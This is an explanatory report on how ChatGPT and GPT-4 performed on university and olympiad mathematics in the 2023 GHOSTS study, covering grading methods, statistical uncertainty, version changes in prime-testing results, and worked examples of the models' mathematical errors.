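# How ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed on university and olympiad mathematics, and where language models succeed and fail

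## The models and the ways of testing them on mathematics

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The best-known chatbot built from such a model is OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2023 mathematicians tested ChatGPT and its successor, GPT-4, on university mathematics and olympiad problems. Olympiads are competitions for school pupils, with problems that even professional mathematicians can find hard. Scores mostly fell as the tasks got harder.

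The failures that graders recorded in 2023 are evidence only about the models of that year. By December 2026, reasoning models, which are later language models trained to write out long working before answering, had solved every problem of an International Mathematical Olympiad and proved theorems that mathematicians had left open.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a single digit can be a token too. Given a question q and whatever text follows it so far, the network computes a probability for every token it could add. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, puts it at the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product,

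p(x₁ … xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

and the model produces the answer one factor at a time. It cannot go back and change a token, only add more text after it. Since the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can also get a different answer on a second try.

Each run of the model sends the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation can go into any one token. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that language models did so badly at arithmetic at least partly because they cannot spend longer on a harder sum before answering. To answer 29 + 57 straight away, for example, a model has to produce the 8 of 86 first, and the 8 depends on a carry from the units column that has not been written down. With two-digit numbers the network may manage the carry internally, or the sum may have appeared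 in its training data, but neither is likely with eight-digit numbers.

Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of column addition before the answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, and then the answer. Above a certain size, models trained this way on sums of up to eight digits learned to add. They also improved steadily with size on sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in their training. Models trained only on questions and answers did not learn to add at any size tested, and failed completely on the longer sums. Scratchpads also helped a much larger model evaluate polynomials. After being shown four examples, it got 8.8% of new cases right without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one.

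Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without extra training by placing eight worked examples before the question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer, but after an example with working it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on school word problems. On one-step problems it made little difference or slightly lowered scores, and small models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they answered directly.

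Written working could help a model through its content or through extra computation, since each additional token requires another run of the network. Wei and colleagues separated the two effects by having the model print a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, before its answer. Scores were about the same as with no working, both in this test and when the working came after the answer. In these experiments, then, extra computation was not enough by itself. The steps had to have content and come before the answer, so that later tokens could build on them.

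However, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that writing steps in a scratchpad keeps earlier results available for reuse but does not check whether each result follows from the one before. A wrong line stays in the text, and later lines tend to build on it.

In early 2023, ChatGPT consisted of the network and the text of the conversation, and OpenAI had not yet connected it to any program that could calculate. It produced the answer to a multiplication such as 17 × 24 by next-token prediction, just as it produced the sentence around it. It could not generate hidden working, so any working had to appear in the reply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, the company began admitting people from a waiting list in March 2023 to try a version that could run Python code, and opened it to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan that July.

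### The models and their dates

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using models from its GPT-3.5 family, and revised it often. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) graded the versions of 9 January and 30 January 2023. OpenAI advertised the second as having "improved factuality and mathematical capabilities". It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, at first to paying subscribers.

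Reasoning models date from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as the first of a series "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". The model does this thinking by writing out a long stretch of working before its reply. Reasoning models do this by default, whereas Nye and colleagues had to teach models to write out their working for each task, and Wei and colleagues had to prompt them with examples.

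Nobody can now repeat the GPT-4 experiments as the researchers ran them. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, though programmers could still use it for a while through the company's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the original March 2023 version closed there on 26 March 2026, and the June 2023 version and the later GPT-4 Turbo had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. GPT-4 is now gone from the API too. OpenAI never published the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so outsiders cannot run their own copy. The two ChatGPT versions from January 2023 were also short-lived, and OpenAI was updating the model again by 13 February. The record of prompts, replies and marks survives, and Frieder and colleagues dated every entry in it.

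### Five kinds of task

GHOSTS, a set of 709 prompts, contains every kind of task that matters later in this report. The simplest is recalling a definition, which requires no reasoning. For example, a prompt may ask what a Banach space is. It is a vector space with a notion of length, in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Frieder and colleagues also reversed this task by describing an object and asking for its name.

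GHOSTS also tests calculation. One prompt asks for the value of 101³ − 3·101² + 3·101 − 1. Working through the terms one by one gives the answer, but it is quicker to notice that the expression equals (101 − 1)³, which is a million.

To complete a proof, a model must supply a piece removed from a finished argument. Frieder and colleagues sometimes marked the gap and sometimes cut the proof short and asked for the rest. The missing piece might be an appeal to the mean value theorem, which states that somewhere between two points on a smooth curve, the slope equals the average slope between them.

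GHOSTS takes its textbook proof exercises from books for advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students. One exercise, from Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, is to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B. (Compactness is a technical condition under which an infinite set behaves, for many purposes, like a finite one.) The proof is short. The pairs (a, b) form a compact set, addition is continuous, and continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets. The student has to know these facts and see that together they prove the result.

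Knowing which topic an olympiad problem belongs to usually doesn't reveal the idea needed to solve it. One problem in Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, the source of the olympiad prompts in GHOSTS, is to prove that an a × b rectangle can be covered by 1 × n strips exactly when n divides a or n divides b. If n divides a side, the strips can be laid in rows. A 6 × 6 board and strips of length 4 illustrate the other direction. The area doesn't rule out a covering, because 36 is 9 × 4. But if the board is coloured along its diagonals, using four colours in rotation, every strip covers one square of each colour, so nine strips would cover nine squares of each. The board has 9, 10, 9 and 8 squares of the four colours, so no covering exists. Thinking of the colouring is harder than checking the argument, which takes about a minute.

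Most people would put these five tasks in roughly this order of difficulty, and the marks in GHOSTS broadly followed a mathematician's ranking. They might not have, because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for a model, and vice versa. People need years of study to reach the course that defines a Banach space, whereas for a model the definition is one more sentence printed in many books. A child with a pencil can add two eight-digit numbers, but the models that Nye and colleagues trained without a scratchpad could not. The same researchers mention that language models of the time could write a correct short program and then fail to predict its output.

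Within a single kind of task, human rankings of difficulty could fail completely to predict a model's mistakes. Frieder and colleagues found that ChatGPT's mistakes in algebra did not seem to depend on the complexity of the expression. It would complete a complicated manipulation and then go wrong when rearranging a few terms. Human examinations are therefore a doubtful guide to a model's ability, because examiners can usually assume that a student who solves a hard question could have solved an easy one, and that assumption was unsafe with these models.

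### Marking the answers

The easiest way to mark mathematics is the final-answer test, which checks only the number or formula at the end. A computer can mark thousands of questions this way, and two collections that suit it are common in published results. GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, holds about 8,500 school-level word problems. Each takes a few steps of elementary arithmetic and has a single number as its answer. MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year, holds 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, sorted by subject and into five levels of difficulty. Every problem comes with a full worked solution, but the final answer is short enough for a program to check. As earlier baselines, Frieder and colleagues cite 58% on GSM8K for PaLM, a 2022 Google model that was given worked examples and an external calculator, and about 50% on MATH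 for Minerva, a relative of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text.

A final-answer test can give full marks to faulty working and none to working that is almost right. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which a model had reached the right number, and in two of them the working was faulty and the number was right by coincidence. They also read 50 solutions with a wrong number, and in 46% of those the working was almost right, apart from a minor error such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. Two in fifty is not many, but these problems were short, and a longer argument that ends in a small whole number probably leaves more room for luck. The test can't be used for the exercise about A + B, which has no final answer to compare.

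Full-proof grading, in which a person marks the whole written argument, deals with this. A grader can catch a missing step, an overlooked special case, or an argument that assumes what it set out to prove. Experts usually do this grading, and it is slow. The 1,636 ratings by Frieder and colleagues took several hundred hours of work by people with at least a master's degree in mathematics, and a second assessor looked at only a small random sample from each part of the collection. Graders can disagree about how much credit a partial idea deserves. They can also miss a gap in confident prose, which was a risk here because ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost never expressed doubt, even in answers that were completely wrong.

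A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a program, instead of a human reader, can verify that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program cannot verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a problem can produce an easier claim, or a false one, without any error message. A proof can also pass the check without teaching a human reader anything. GHOSTS consists of ordinary mathematical prose, which such a program cannot check.

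None of these methods guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. A proof reproduced from memory earns full marks from a professor and passes Lean just as a new one does. Exercises from famous textbooks are especially likely to be in the training data, because worked solutions circulate online. Frieder and colleagues tried to include some material that was unlikely to be there. For example, they took integrals from a dataset that stores them in Polish notation, where the operation comes before the numbers (+ 2 3 for 2 + 3), and converted them by hand. But OpenAI has not disclosed what text it trained GPT-4 on, so for most questions nobody outside the company could tell whether the training data included them. The better defence is to use questions that did not exist when training ended, such as a competition paper on the day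 of the contest, although even a new question can closely resemble an old one.

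## The GHOSTS study and its overall results

The first draft of Frieder and colleagues' study, posted on 31 January 2023, covered only ChatGPT. In July they added a second ChatGPT version and GPT-4. Most of the evidence on ChatGPT's mathematical ability at the time was single conversations shared online, and the few written studies did not say which version they had used. For GHOSTS, mathematicians gave dated versions of the models a fixed set of prompts and graded every answer on the same scale.

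### How the mathematicians built and marked it

The 709 prompts fall into six groups, whose names supply the letters of GHOSTS (the T comes from MATH). The groups contain 17 files in total. A file usually holds prompts of one kind from one source, such as the exercises in one or two chapters of a textbook. Frieder and colleagues reported an average for each file. To save marking time, they tested GPT-4 only on miniGHOSTS, which has ten prompts from every file.

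| Group | What the prompts ask for | Prompts in GHOSTS | Prompts in miniGHOSTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | Proofs of exercises from three university textbooks | 130 | 50 |
| Holes-in-Proofs | The missing part of a proof or worked solution | 162 | 30 |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | Solutions to competition problems | 101 | 10 |
| Symbolic-Integration | Integrals | 100 | 10 |
| MATH | Solutions to school competition problems | 138 | 40 |
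| Search-Engine-Aspects | Definitions, names of objects, outlines of well-known proofs | 78 | 30 |

The researchers entered each prompt in a new chat on ChatGPT's website so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. They counted only the first reply because they thought a user should not need a long exchange to get a solution. They used the website because few people had access to the API at the time, but the website gave them no control over settings such as how randomly the model chose each token.

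Both January versions of ChatGPT answered all 709 prompts and another 24 that reworded olympiad problems. GPT-4 answered 170 prompts, which brought the total to 1,636 answers (2 × 733 + 170). Members of the research team, some of them professors, did all the grading, and the more senior mathematicians graded the harder prompts.

The rating runs from 1 to 5. All the examples below except the first come from the grading guide, which illustrates the scale with questions about prime divisors.

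| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely correct | 3 and 37, as the prime divisors of 111 |
| 4 | Mostly correct | 3 and 37, as the prime divisors of 222 (2 is missing) |
| 3 | Partly correct | 3 and 6, as the prime divisors of 111 |
| 2 | On the right question but entirely wrong | 8 and 6, as the prime divisors of 111 |
| 1 | Question not understood | Facts about differential equations, in reply to a question on number theory |

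Proofs require more judgement to grade. One exercise is to show that in any vector space 0x = 0 and a0 = 0, where x is a vector and a is a number. ChatGPT proved one claim but gave a nonsensical argument for the other, and the grader scored the answer 3.

Any answer rated 2, 3 or 4 also needed at least one error code. Code e1 means missing information, e2 a few wrong or vague statements, e3 many such statements, and e4 wrong calculations. Code e5 covers faulty logic and has five subtypes: trying to prove something irrelevant, leaving out a step, overlooking a special case, drawing a conclusion that does not follow, and arguing in a circle. The vector space answer got two of these, for a missing step and an unsupported conclusion. Code e6 is for breaking the problem's rules, for instance by adding odd numbers in a puzzle that allows only even ones.

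Separate warning codes mark faults that do not make an answer wrong, such as rambling or changing the notation. For example, when a grader asked for a famous theorem, ChatGPT quoted Euclid's statement about the squares on the sides of a right-angled triangle but didn't mention that this is Pythagoras' theorem. The answer got a 5 and a warning.

Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, the midpoint of 2 and 5. They started from 2 because an answer gets that much just for addressing the right question, so a model passes by earning, on average, half of the remaining marks. It could do this by giving perfect answers to half of the questions and worthless answers to the rest, so a pass doesn't mean that a user could rely on a typical answer.

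### The scores

The 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20, the 30 January version 3.29 and GPT-4 4.15. If a score of 2 counts as zero, these averages are 40%, 43% and 72% of the available marks. A quarter of the answers from the 9 January version were completely correct.

Both versions of ChatGPT scored below the pass mark on most of the collection. GPT-4 passed 15 of the 17 files, some barely, but failed the second chapter of Rudin's *Functional Analysis* and the olympiad problems. According to Frieder and colleagues, the two ChatGPT versions and GPT-4 scored 3.93, 3.97 and 4.56 on looking up facts, and 3.17, 3.22 and 3.80 on the textbook exercises. Prompt length had no clear effect on the rating, so it does not explain the lower scores on harder mathematics.

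The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could handle undergraduate mathematics but "fails on graduate-level difficulty", and that all three models were well below the level of a graduate student. The results support these conclusions less firmly than the wording suggests. GPT-4's score of 3.80 on the textbook exercises is above the pass mark, and it failed only one textbook file, the one from Rudin's second chapter, based on ten answers. Graduate students might well have scored higher than 3.80 on these exercises, but the study had no human comparison group.

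GPT-4 wrote longer answers than ChatGPT and almost always added context, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Graders gave it many more warnings for rambling, but they also thought the extra material often improved the answer, which may explain some of GPT-4's lead.

The graders rated how confident each answer sounded, as high, medium or low, and almost always chose "high". The exceptions they describe are some olympiad answers in which ChatGPT named a general theory that could solve the problem but added that applying it would be hard. Since the tone hardly varied, readers could learn almost nothing from it about whether an answer was right. Frieder and colleagues were particularly worried about students, who were likely to use ChatGPT on textbook exercises and might not be able to spot its mistakes.

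For comparison, the researchers briefly tried Codex, another OpenAI model. They showed it and ChatGPT the same statement twice, once with the symbols typed directly and once in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, and asked whether the two versions were equivalent. ChatGPT said they were, and justified its answer by describing "subscripted parentheses" that did not exist. Codex also said they were equivalent, but added that it was not sure. Both answers were correct, so the example shows only that a language model of that time could express doubt, not that Codex did so when it was likely to be wrong.

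### How much weight the scores can bear

The averages of 3.29 and 4.15 are not quite comparable because they come from different mixtures of questions. Olympiad problems and integrals, on which ChatGPT did badly, make up 28% of GHOSTS but only 12% of miniGHOSTS. Reweighting the January scores to match would raise their average by perhaps 0.2, which still leaves a large gap. GPT-4 was clearly better overall. On the same 170 prompts, it got almost twice as many perfect ratings as the ChatGPT versions and about half as many 1s and 2s.

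The results for single files are much less certain. Frieder and colleagues argue that a double-digit number of answers per file makes their conclusions robust, but for GPT-4 the number was ten. On integrals it averaged exactly 3.50, with a standard deviation of 1.43 and therefore a standard error of about 0.45 (1.43/√10). For ten observations, a 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either way, or from roughly 2.5 to 4.5, so GPT-4's true average on such integrals could have been a clear fail or a comfortable pass. Losing one more point on a single answer would have lowered its average to 3.4, and it would have failed the file.

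This calculation treats the ten prompts as a random sample, but the researchers did not choose them at random. They looked for sets of ten on which the 30 January version's scores had about the same average and spread as on the whole file, then picked one by hand for mathematical variety. They describe miniGHOSTS as a way to compare a model with that version of ChatGPT, not as an absolute measure of ability. A list of the files that GPT-4 passed and failed uses it as an absolute measure.

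A second assessor checked small samples of fewer than ten ratings each and could ask the first assessor to reconsider. Reviewing an existing mark is a weaker check than marking the answer independently. Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that having several people mark each answer would help resolve disagreements, but they chose to spend the time on a larger collection.

The study also can't fully separate the difficulty of the mathematics from the strictness of the marker, because senior mathematicians marked the harder prompts. If professors mark more severely than people with a master's degree, answers of equal quality would score lower on harder questions. This is unlikely to explain much of the fall in scores, since three quarters of the 9 January version's olympiad answers got a 2, the mark for an answer with nothing of value in it. But it could affect smaller differences between files.

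At least one bad answer got past the researchers. They printed the three best and three worst answers of the 9 January version for several parts of the collection, and one of the "best" is wrong. The problem, which comes from MATH, is to count the solutions of cos(x/4) = cos x with 0 < x < 24π. The prompt gave the first step of the solution, which rewrites the equation as

−2 sin(5x/8) sin(3x/8) = 0,

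and asked for the rest. One of the two sines must be zero, so x is a multiple of 8π/5 or of 8π/3. ChatGPT got this far. It then listed five multiples of 8π/5 and three multiples of 8π/3, and answered 8.

There are 14 multiples of 8π/5 and 8 multiples of 8π/3 between 0 and 24π, excluding the endpoints. Two numbers, 8π and 16π, are on both lists, so the correct count is 14 + 8 − 2 = 20. ChatGPT left out the first solution, 8π/5, and stopped both lists early. It also counted 8π twice, as 40π/5 and as 24π/3. Checking the final answer would have exposed the mistake, but a human reader could easily be satisfied by the sound method and tidy layout.

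One such mistake hardly affects an average over 709 prompts, but a few could noticeably change the average for a file of ten prompts. Nobody knows how many mistakes there are, because so few answers had a second reader. Other mathematicians could find out, since the answers, marks and comments are public. Frieder and colleagues had to withhold some prompts for copyright reasons, but they give the book page for those.

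A footnote in the grading guide lists the prime factors of 30030 as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, leaving out 13. The guide also uses 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13 as an example of an answer containing a wrong statement, although all five are prime factors of 30030 and the only fault is that 11 is missing. The error affects no scores. It appears in both the July 2023 preprint and the final version for the NeurIPS conference that December.

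### Changes from one version to the next

OpenAI had advertised better mathematics in the 30 January version, but the average rating rose by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. Ratings of individual prompts changed much more. Both January versions got about the same number of 4s on miniGHOSTS, but fewer than half of the prompts that earned a 4 were the same.

The update may have made ChatGPT better at some prompts and worse at others. But its answers also vary by chance, so asking the 9 January version every prompt twice might have produced similar changes. The researchers recorded only one answer per prompt from each version, so their data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, one rated answer, like a screenshot of one success or failure, is weak evidence of what a model can do.

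In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared later versions on four kinds of task, including mathematics. Through the API, they used snapshots, which are dated copies of a model that OpenAI keeps available for a while. They asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

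The models had changed how they laid out their replies. For 17077, which is prime, the March GPT-4 wrote out a plan to test every prime up to the square root and followed it to the right answer. The June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction and wrote only "No". Its replies to the 500 questions averaged about 4 characters, compared with 821 in March. The March GPT-3.5 tended to begin with "No" and then, after some reasoning, conclude that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the "No" as its answer.

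Some users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the result seemed to confirm it. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. James Zou, one of the three researchers, said there that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June GPT-4 almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They thought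 all four snapshots were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the models' working. For 19997, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed the primes it had to try, up to 139, and then wrote, without showing any division, that none of them divides the number. The two concluded that in most cases the models had only imitated a test for primes. They admit that the line between imitating a test and performing one is unclear, because a model might state correctly that 7 does not divide a number without writing down the remainder.

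In October 2023 Chen and colleagues revised their study, adding 500 randomly chosen composite numbers to balance the test. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing, which is consistent with calling almost every number composite. But the March GPT-4 scored too high to have called almost every number prime. If it still recognised about 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites.

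The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. Their numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of all composites in that range have such a factor, so a random sample consists mostly of easy cases, such as even numbers. The March GPT-4 could apparently spot many of these, but failed on numbers that required a long series of divisions.

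GPT-4's answers to this prompt did get worse between March and June, though by much less than the first figures suggested. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which OpenAI can alter with cheaper additional training. They expect capabilities to stay much the same between updates while behaviour varies. Chen and colleagues found a similar change in a programming test, where the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. By June the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which were enough on their own to stop a program from running.

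Whether a model has lost an ability or only changed how it tends to respond may not matter much to users, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, because a prompt that used to work has stopped working either way. It matters more for judging what a model can do in mathematics. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a model that can solve the problems from one that tends to answer yes, and an update that switches its usual answer to no can make it look as if it has lost an ability. This is less of a problem for GHOSTS because its graders read the whole answer and few of its prompts can be answered with a yes or a no.

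## Definitions, missing steps and calculations in GHOSTS

ChatGPT did best in GHOSTS at naming a mathematical object from its description. Frieder and colleagues wrote 30 prompts of this kind, usually about objects from university courses, and the 9 January version averaged 4.30 on them. The same version averaged 2.51 on integrals, some of which a school pupil could do.

### Names and definitions

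In the public *GHOSTS* files, 20 of these 30 answers have the top mark. ChatGPT gave "Banach space" for a complete normed space and "compact operator" for a linear operator that maps bounded sets to relatively compact ones. Another prompt, about smooth functions that "decay faster than every polynomial", was loosely worded, since most polynomials grow. ChatGPT still correctly named the Schwartz functions, and the grader called this impressive.

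This is useful to someone who remembers what an object does but has forgotten its name, and they can easily check the name in a textbook. Frieder and colleagues recommended ChatGPT as a kind of mathematical search engine.

When ChatGPT got a name wrong, it usually gave the name of a related idea.

| Description in the prompt | 9 January version | 30 January version | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
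| Function for which the preimage of every open set is open | Open function | Continuous function | Continuous function |
| Nonnegative functions that add up to 1 | Partition of unity | Probability simplex | Partition of unity |
| Numbers λ for which A − λI is not invertible | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalues | Spectrum |
| Random variables for which the probability of differing from X by more than ε tends to 0, for every ε | Almost sure convergence | Almost sure convergence | Convergence in probability |

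Defining the spectrum as the set of eigenvalues would be right in a first course on linear algebra, where all the spaces are finite-dimensional. In infinite dimensions, the spectrum can include numbers that are not eigenvalues. For example, the operator that turns (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) never produces a sequence starting with 1, so it is not invertible and 0 is in its spectrum. But 0 is not an eigenvalue, because the operator sends only the zero sequence to zero. The grader gave both versions a 4.

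The mistake about convergence is more serious, and both versions got a 2 for it. Suppose that Xₙ equals 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently for each n. The probability of a 1 tends to zero, so the sequence converges to 0 in probability. But the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so almost surely infinitely many of the Xₙ equal 1, and the sequence does not converge almost surely. Probability textbooks discuss "convergence in probability" and "almost sure convergence" side by side, so a model that had learned which words go together, but didn't check the condition in the prompt, could easily confuse them.

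Another 30 prompts ask for definitions. The 9 January version stated most of them correctly but sometimes defined a different sense of the term from the one intended. For "closed", ChatGPT gave the algebraic meaning (a number system is algebraically closed if every non-constant polynomial has a root in it) when the grader meant the topological one (a closed set contains all its limit points). It also strongly favoured the probabilistic meaning of "distribution" over the one in functional analysis, where a distribution is a generalised function, such as the Dirac delta, which assigns to every smooth test function its value at zero.

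GPT-4 did something similar in June 2023. When asked to define weak convergence, it gave only the meaning from probability theory, and the grader took off a point. These misreadings are partly due to the test, since each prompt started a new chat and nothing indicated which branch of mathematics the user meant. A lecturer asked the same question without context might also have picked the wrong meaning, though a careful one would have mentioned both.

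GPT-4 averaged 4.6 on its ten definitions, with no mark below 4. One of the 5s is too generous. GPT-4 correctly defined a Schauder basis, a sequence of vectors from which every vector in the space can be built as an infinite sum in exactly one way. It then added an unrequested example, wrongly claiming that the powers 1, x, x², … form such a basis for the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. A power series that converges on this interval is smooth inside it, so none can equal |x − ½|, which has a corner at x = ½. Polynomials can approximate this function as closely as one likes, but the coefficients have to change as the approximation improves. GPT-4 may have confused being approximated by polynomials with being equal to a power series. The grader noted only that the answer rambled.

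ChatGPT was less reliable at recalling longer material. Frieder and colleagues asked it to outline the proofs of 18 named theorems from functional analysis. The 9 January version recognised almost all the theorems but made mistakes in stating them. It usually listed far too many results as necessary for a proof, and occasionally included one that follows only from the theorem itself, which would make the proof circular.

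### Gaps in proofs

One proof in GHOSTS concerns a function f that is continuous on an interval starting at a and differentiable inside it. If the slope f′(x) approaches a limit L as x approaches a, then f also has slope L at a. The proof applies the mean value theorem to a and a nearby point a + h. Frieder and colleagues deleted the equation that this step produces, and ChatGPT supplied it:

f′(c) = (f(a + h) − f(a)) / h, for some c between a and a + h.

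As h shrinks to zero, c approaches a, so the left side tends to L. The right side therefore also tends to L, and its limit is by definition the slope of f at a.

The prompt named the mean value theorem, so ChatGPT only had to recall what the theorem states and put in the right endpoints. Another prompt, which gave less help, outlines a proof that any open set U on the number line is made up of countably many separate open intervals. The proof sorts the points of U into groups, but the prompt leaves out the rule for deciding when two points belong together. ChatGPT correctly answered that they do if some open interval inside U contains both. It may have recalled this answer too, since Frieder and colleagues took prompts of this type from two textbooks and a public question-and-answer website.

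On average, the 9 January version mostly passed on tasks that involved filling gaps or stating facts. Some of its failures are odd, because the prompt contained nearly everything it needed. One prompt counts the invertible n × n matrices whose entries come from a number system with q elements. It explains that there are qⁿ − 1 choices for the first row, qⁿ − q for the second and qⁿ − q² for the third, and asks for the resulting formula. The answer continues the pattern:

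(qⁿ − 1)(qⁿ − q)(qⁿ − q²) … (qⁿ − qⁿ⁻¹).

ChatGPT changed two expressions that it only needed to copy. Its formula began (qⁿ − 1)(qⁿ⁻¹ − q)(qⁿ⁻² − q²), with the first exponent falling by one in each factor. For n = 2, the second factor is q − q = 0, so the formula would mean that there are no invertible 2 × 2 matrices.

Another prompt asked how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by both 3 and 4. It included a solution that left out the middle steps but ended by stating that there are 8 multiples of 12, which is the answer. ChatGPT divided 100 by 12 and rounded down to 8, which would have completed the solution. But it then divided 12 by 100, "rounded up" to 8, subtracted one 8 from the other and concluded that there were no such integers.

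### Sums and integrals

One of ChatGPT's worst answers to a gap question was on the infinite sum of 2n/3ⁿ⁺¹, starting from n = 1. The prompt does most of the work by deriving a formula for a related finite sum:

r + 2r² + … + m·rᵐ = (m·rᵐ⁺² − (m + 1)·rᵐ⁺¹ + r) / (1 − r)².

Each term 2n/3ⁿ⁺¹ equals 2/3 times n(1/3)ⁿ, so the remaining steps are to set r = 1/3 and let m grow. The first two terms of the numerator then shrink to zero, which leaves r/(1 − r)² = (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Multiplying by 2/3 gives 1/2.

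ChatGPT used r = 2/3, which belongs to a different sum, and substituted infinity for m as though it were an ordinary number. Even with r = 2/3, the formula gives (2/3)/(1/9) = 6, but ChatGPT wrote 2/9 in the numerator and got 2. A rough check would have ruled out 2, because the first four terms of the sum add up to about 0.48 and the later ones shrink quickly.

The integration prompts ask for an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the given one. For x²/2, ChatGPT answered x³/3 + C. The derivative of x³/3 is x², twice the given function, so the correct answer is x³/6 + C. ChatGPT had applied the rule for powers but lost the factor of one half. Frieder and colleagues found that in a number of answers the 9 January version got the structure right, such as the number of terms and the position of the factors, but got the numbers wrong. But for 4x⁷ + sin(1 + x), it correctly gave (4/8)x⁸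 − cos(1 + x) + C.

Sometimes ChatGPT claimed that no formula existed. One such prompt asks for the integral of

(4 + x)(4 + 3x)·e^(x(4 + x)²).

ChatGPT replied that this was "not expressible in terms of elementary functions", meaning powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and combinations of them. But the integral can be solved by differentiating the exponent. By the product rule, the derivative of x(4 + x)² is (4 + x)² + 2x(4 + x), which simplifies to (4 + x)(4 + 3x). This is the factor in front of the exponential, so the answer is e^(x(4 + x)²) + C.

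Some functions that look like this one have no elementary antiderivative, e^(x²) being the standard example, and ChatGPT may have been repeating what textbooks tend to say about them. That doesn't explain its answer to another prompt, the integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)). This expression contains no variable, so its integral is its value, about 0.416, times x, plus a constant. ChatGPT said that the integral "cannot be expressed in terms of elementary functions" and required numerical approximation or special functions.

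Every integral in GHOSTS has an elementary answer, so a reply claiming that none exists was always wrong. This error is harder for a user to catch than a wrong formula, which the user can check by differentiating.

Of the 9 January version's answers to the 100 integrals, 70% scored 2, 13% scored 3, 13% scored 4, and about 4% got full marks. GPT-4 averaged 3.50 on its ten integrals.

### A network trained only to integrate

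*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) had already shown that a neural network could integrate well, and the GHOSTS integrals come from its test set. The network was a small transformer with six layers; ChatGPT is also based on a transformer. Lample and Charton treated integration as translation, so the network took in a function as a string of symbols and output the antiderivative as another string, with no working in between.

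Such a network needs millions of solved examples, which Lample and Charton produced in three ways. The obvious way is to generate random functions and have a computer algebra program integrate them, but this yields only integrals that the program can already do. It is much easier to start from the answer. Differentiating a random function f always works and takes almost no time, and it gives a new problem, f′, whose solution is f. The third way uses integration by parts. If F and G have derivatives f and g, then

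∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

so whenever the collection already contains the integral of fG, the integral of Fg comes almost for free. The three methods together produced 80 million training examples.

On 500 new integrals made by differentiating random functions, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. When it produced ten candidates and a program checked them all, at least one was right for 99.6% of the integrals. Among commercial programs, Mathematica solved 84.0% of the same integrals with a limit of 30 seconds each, and Maple and Matlab solved about two thirds.

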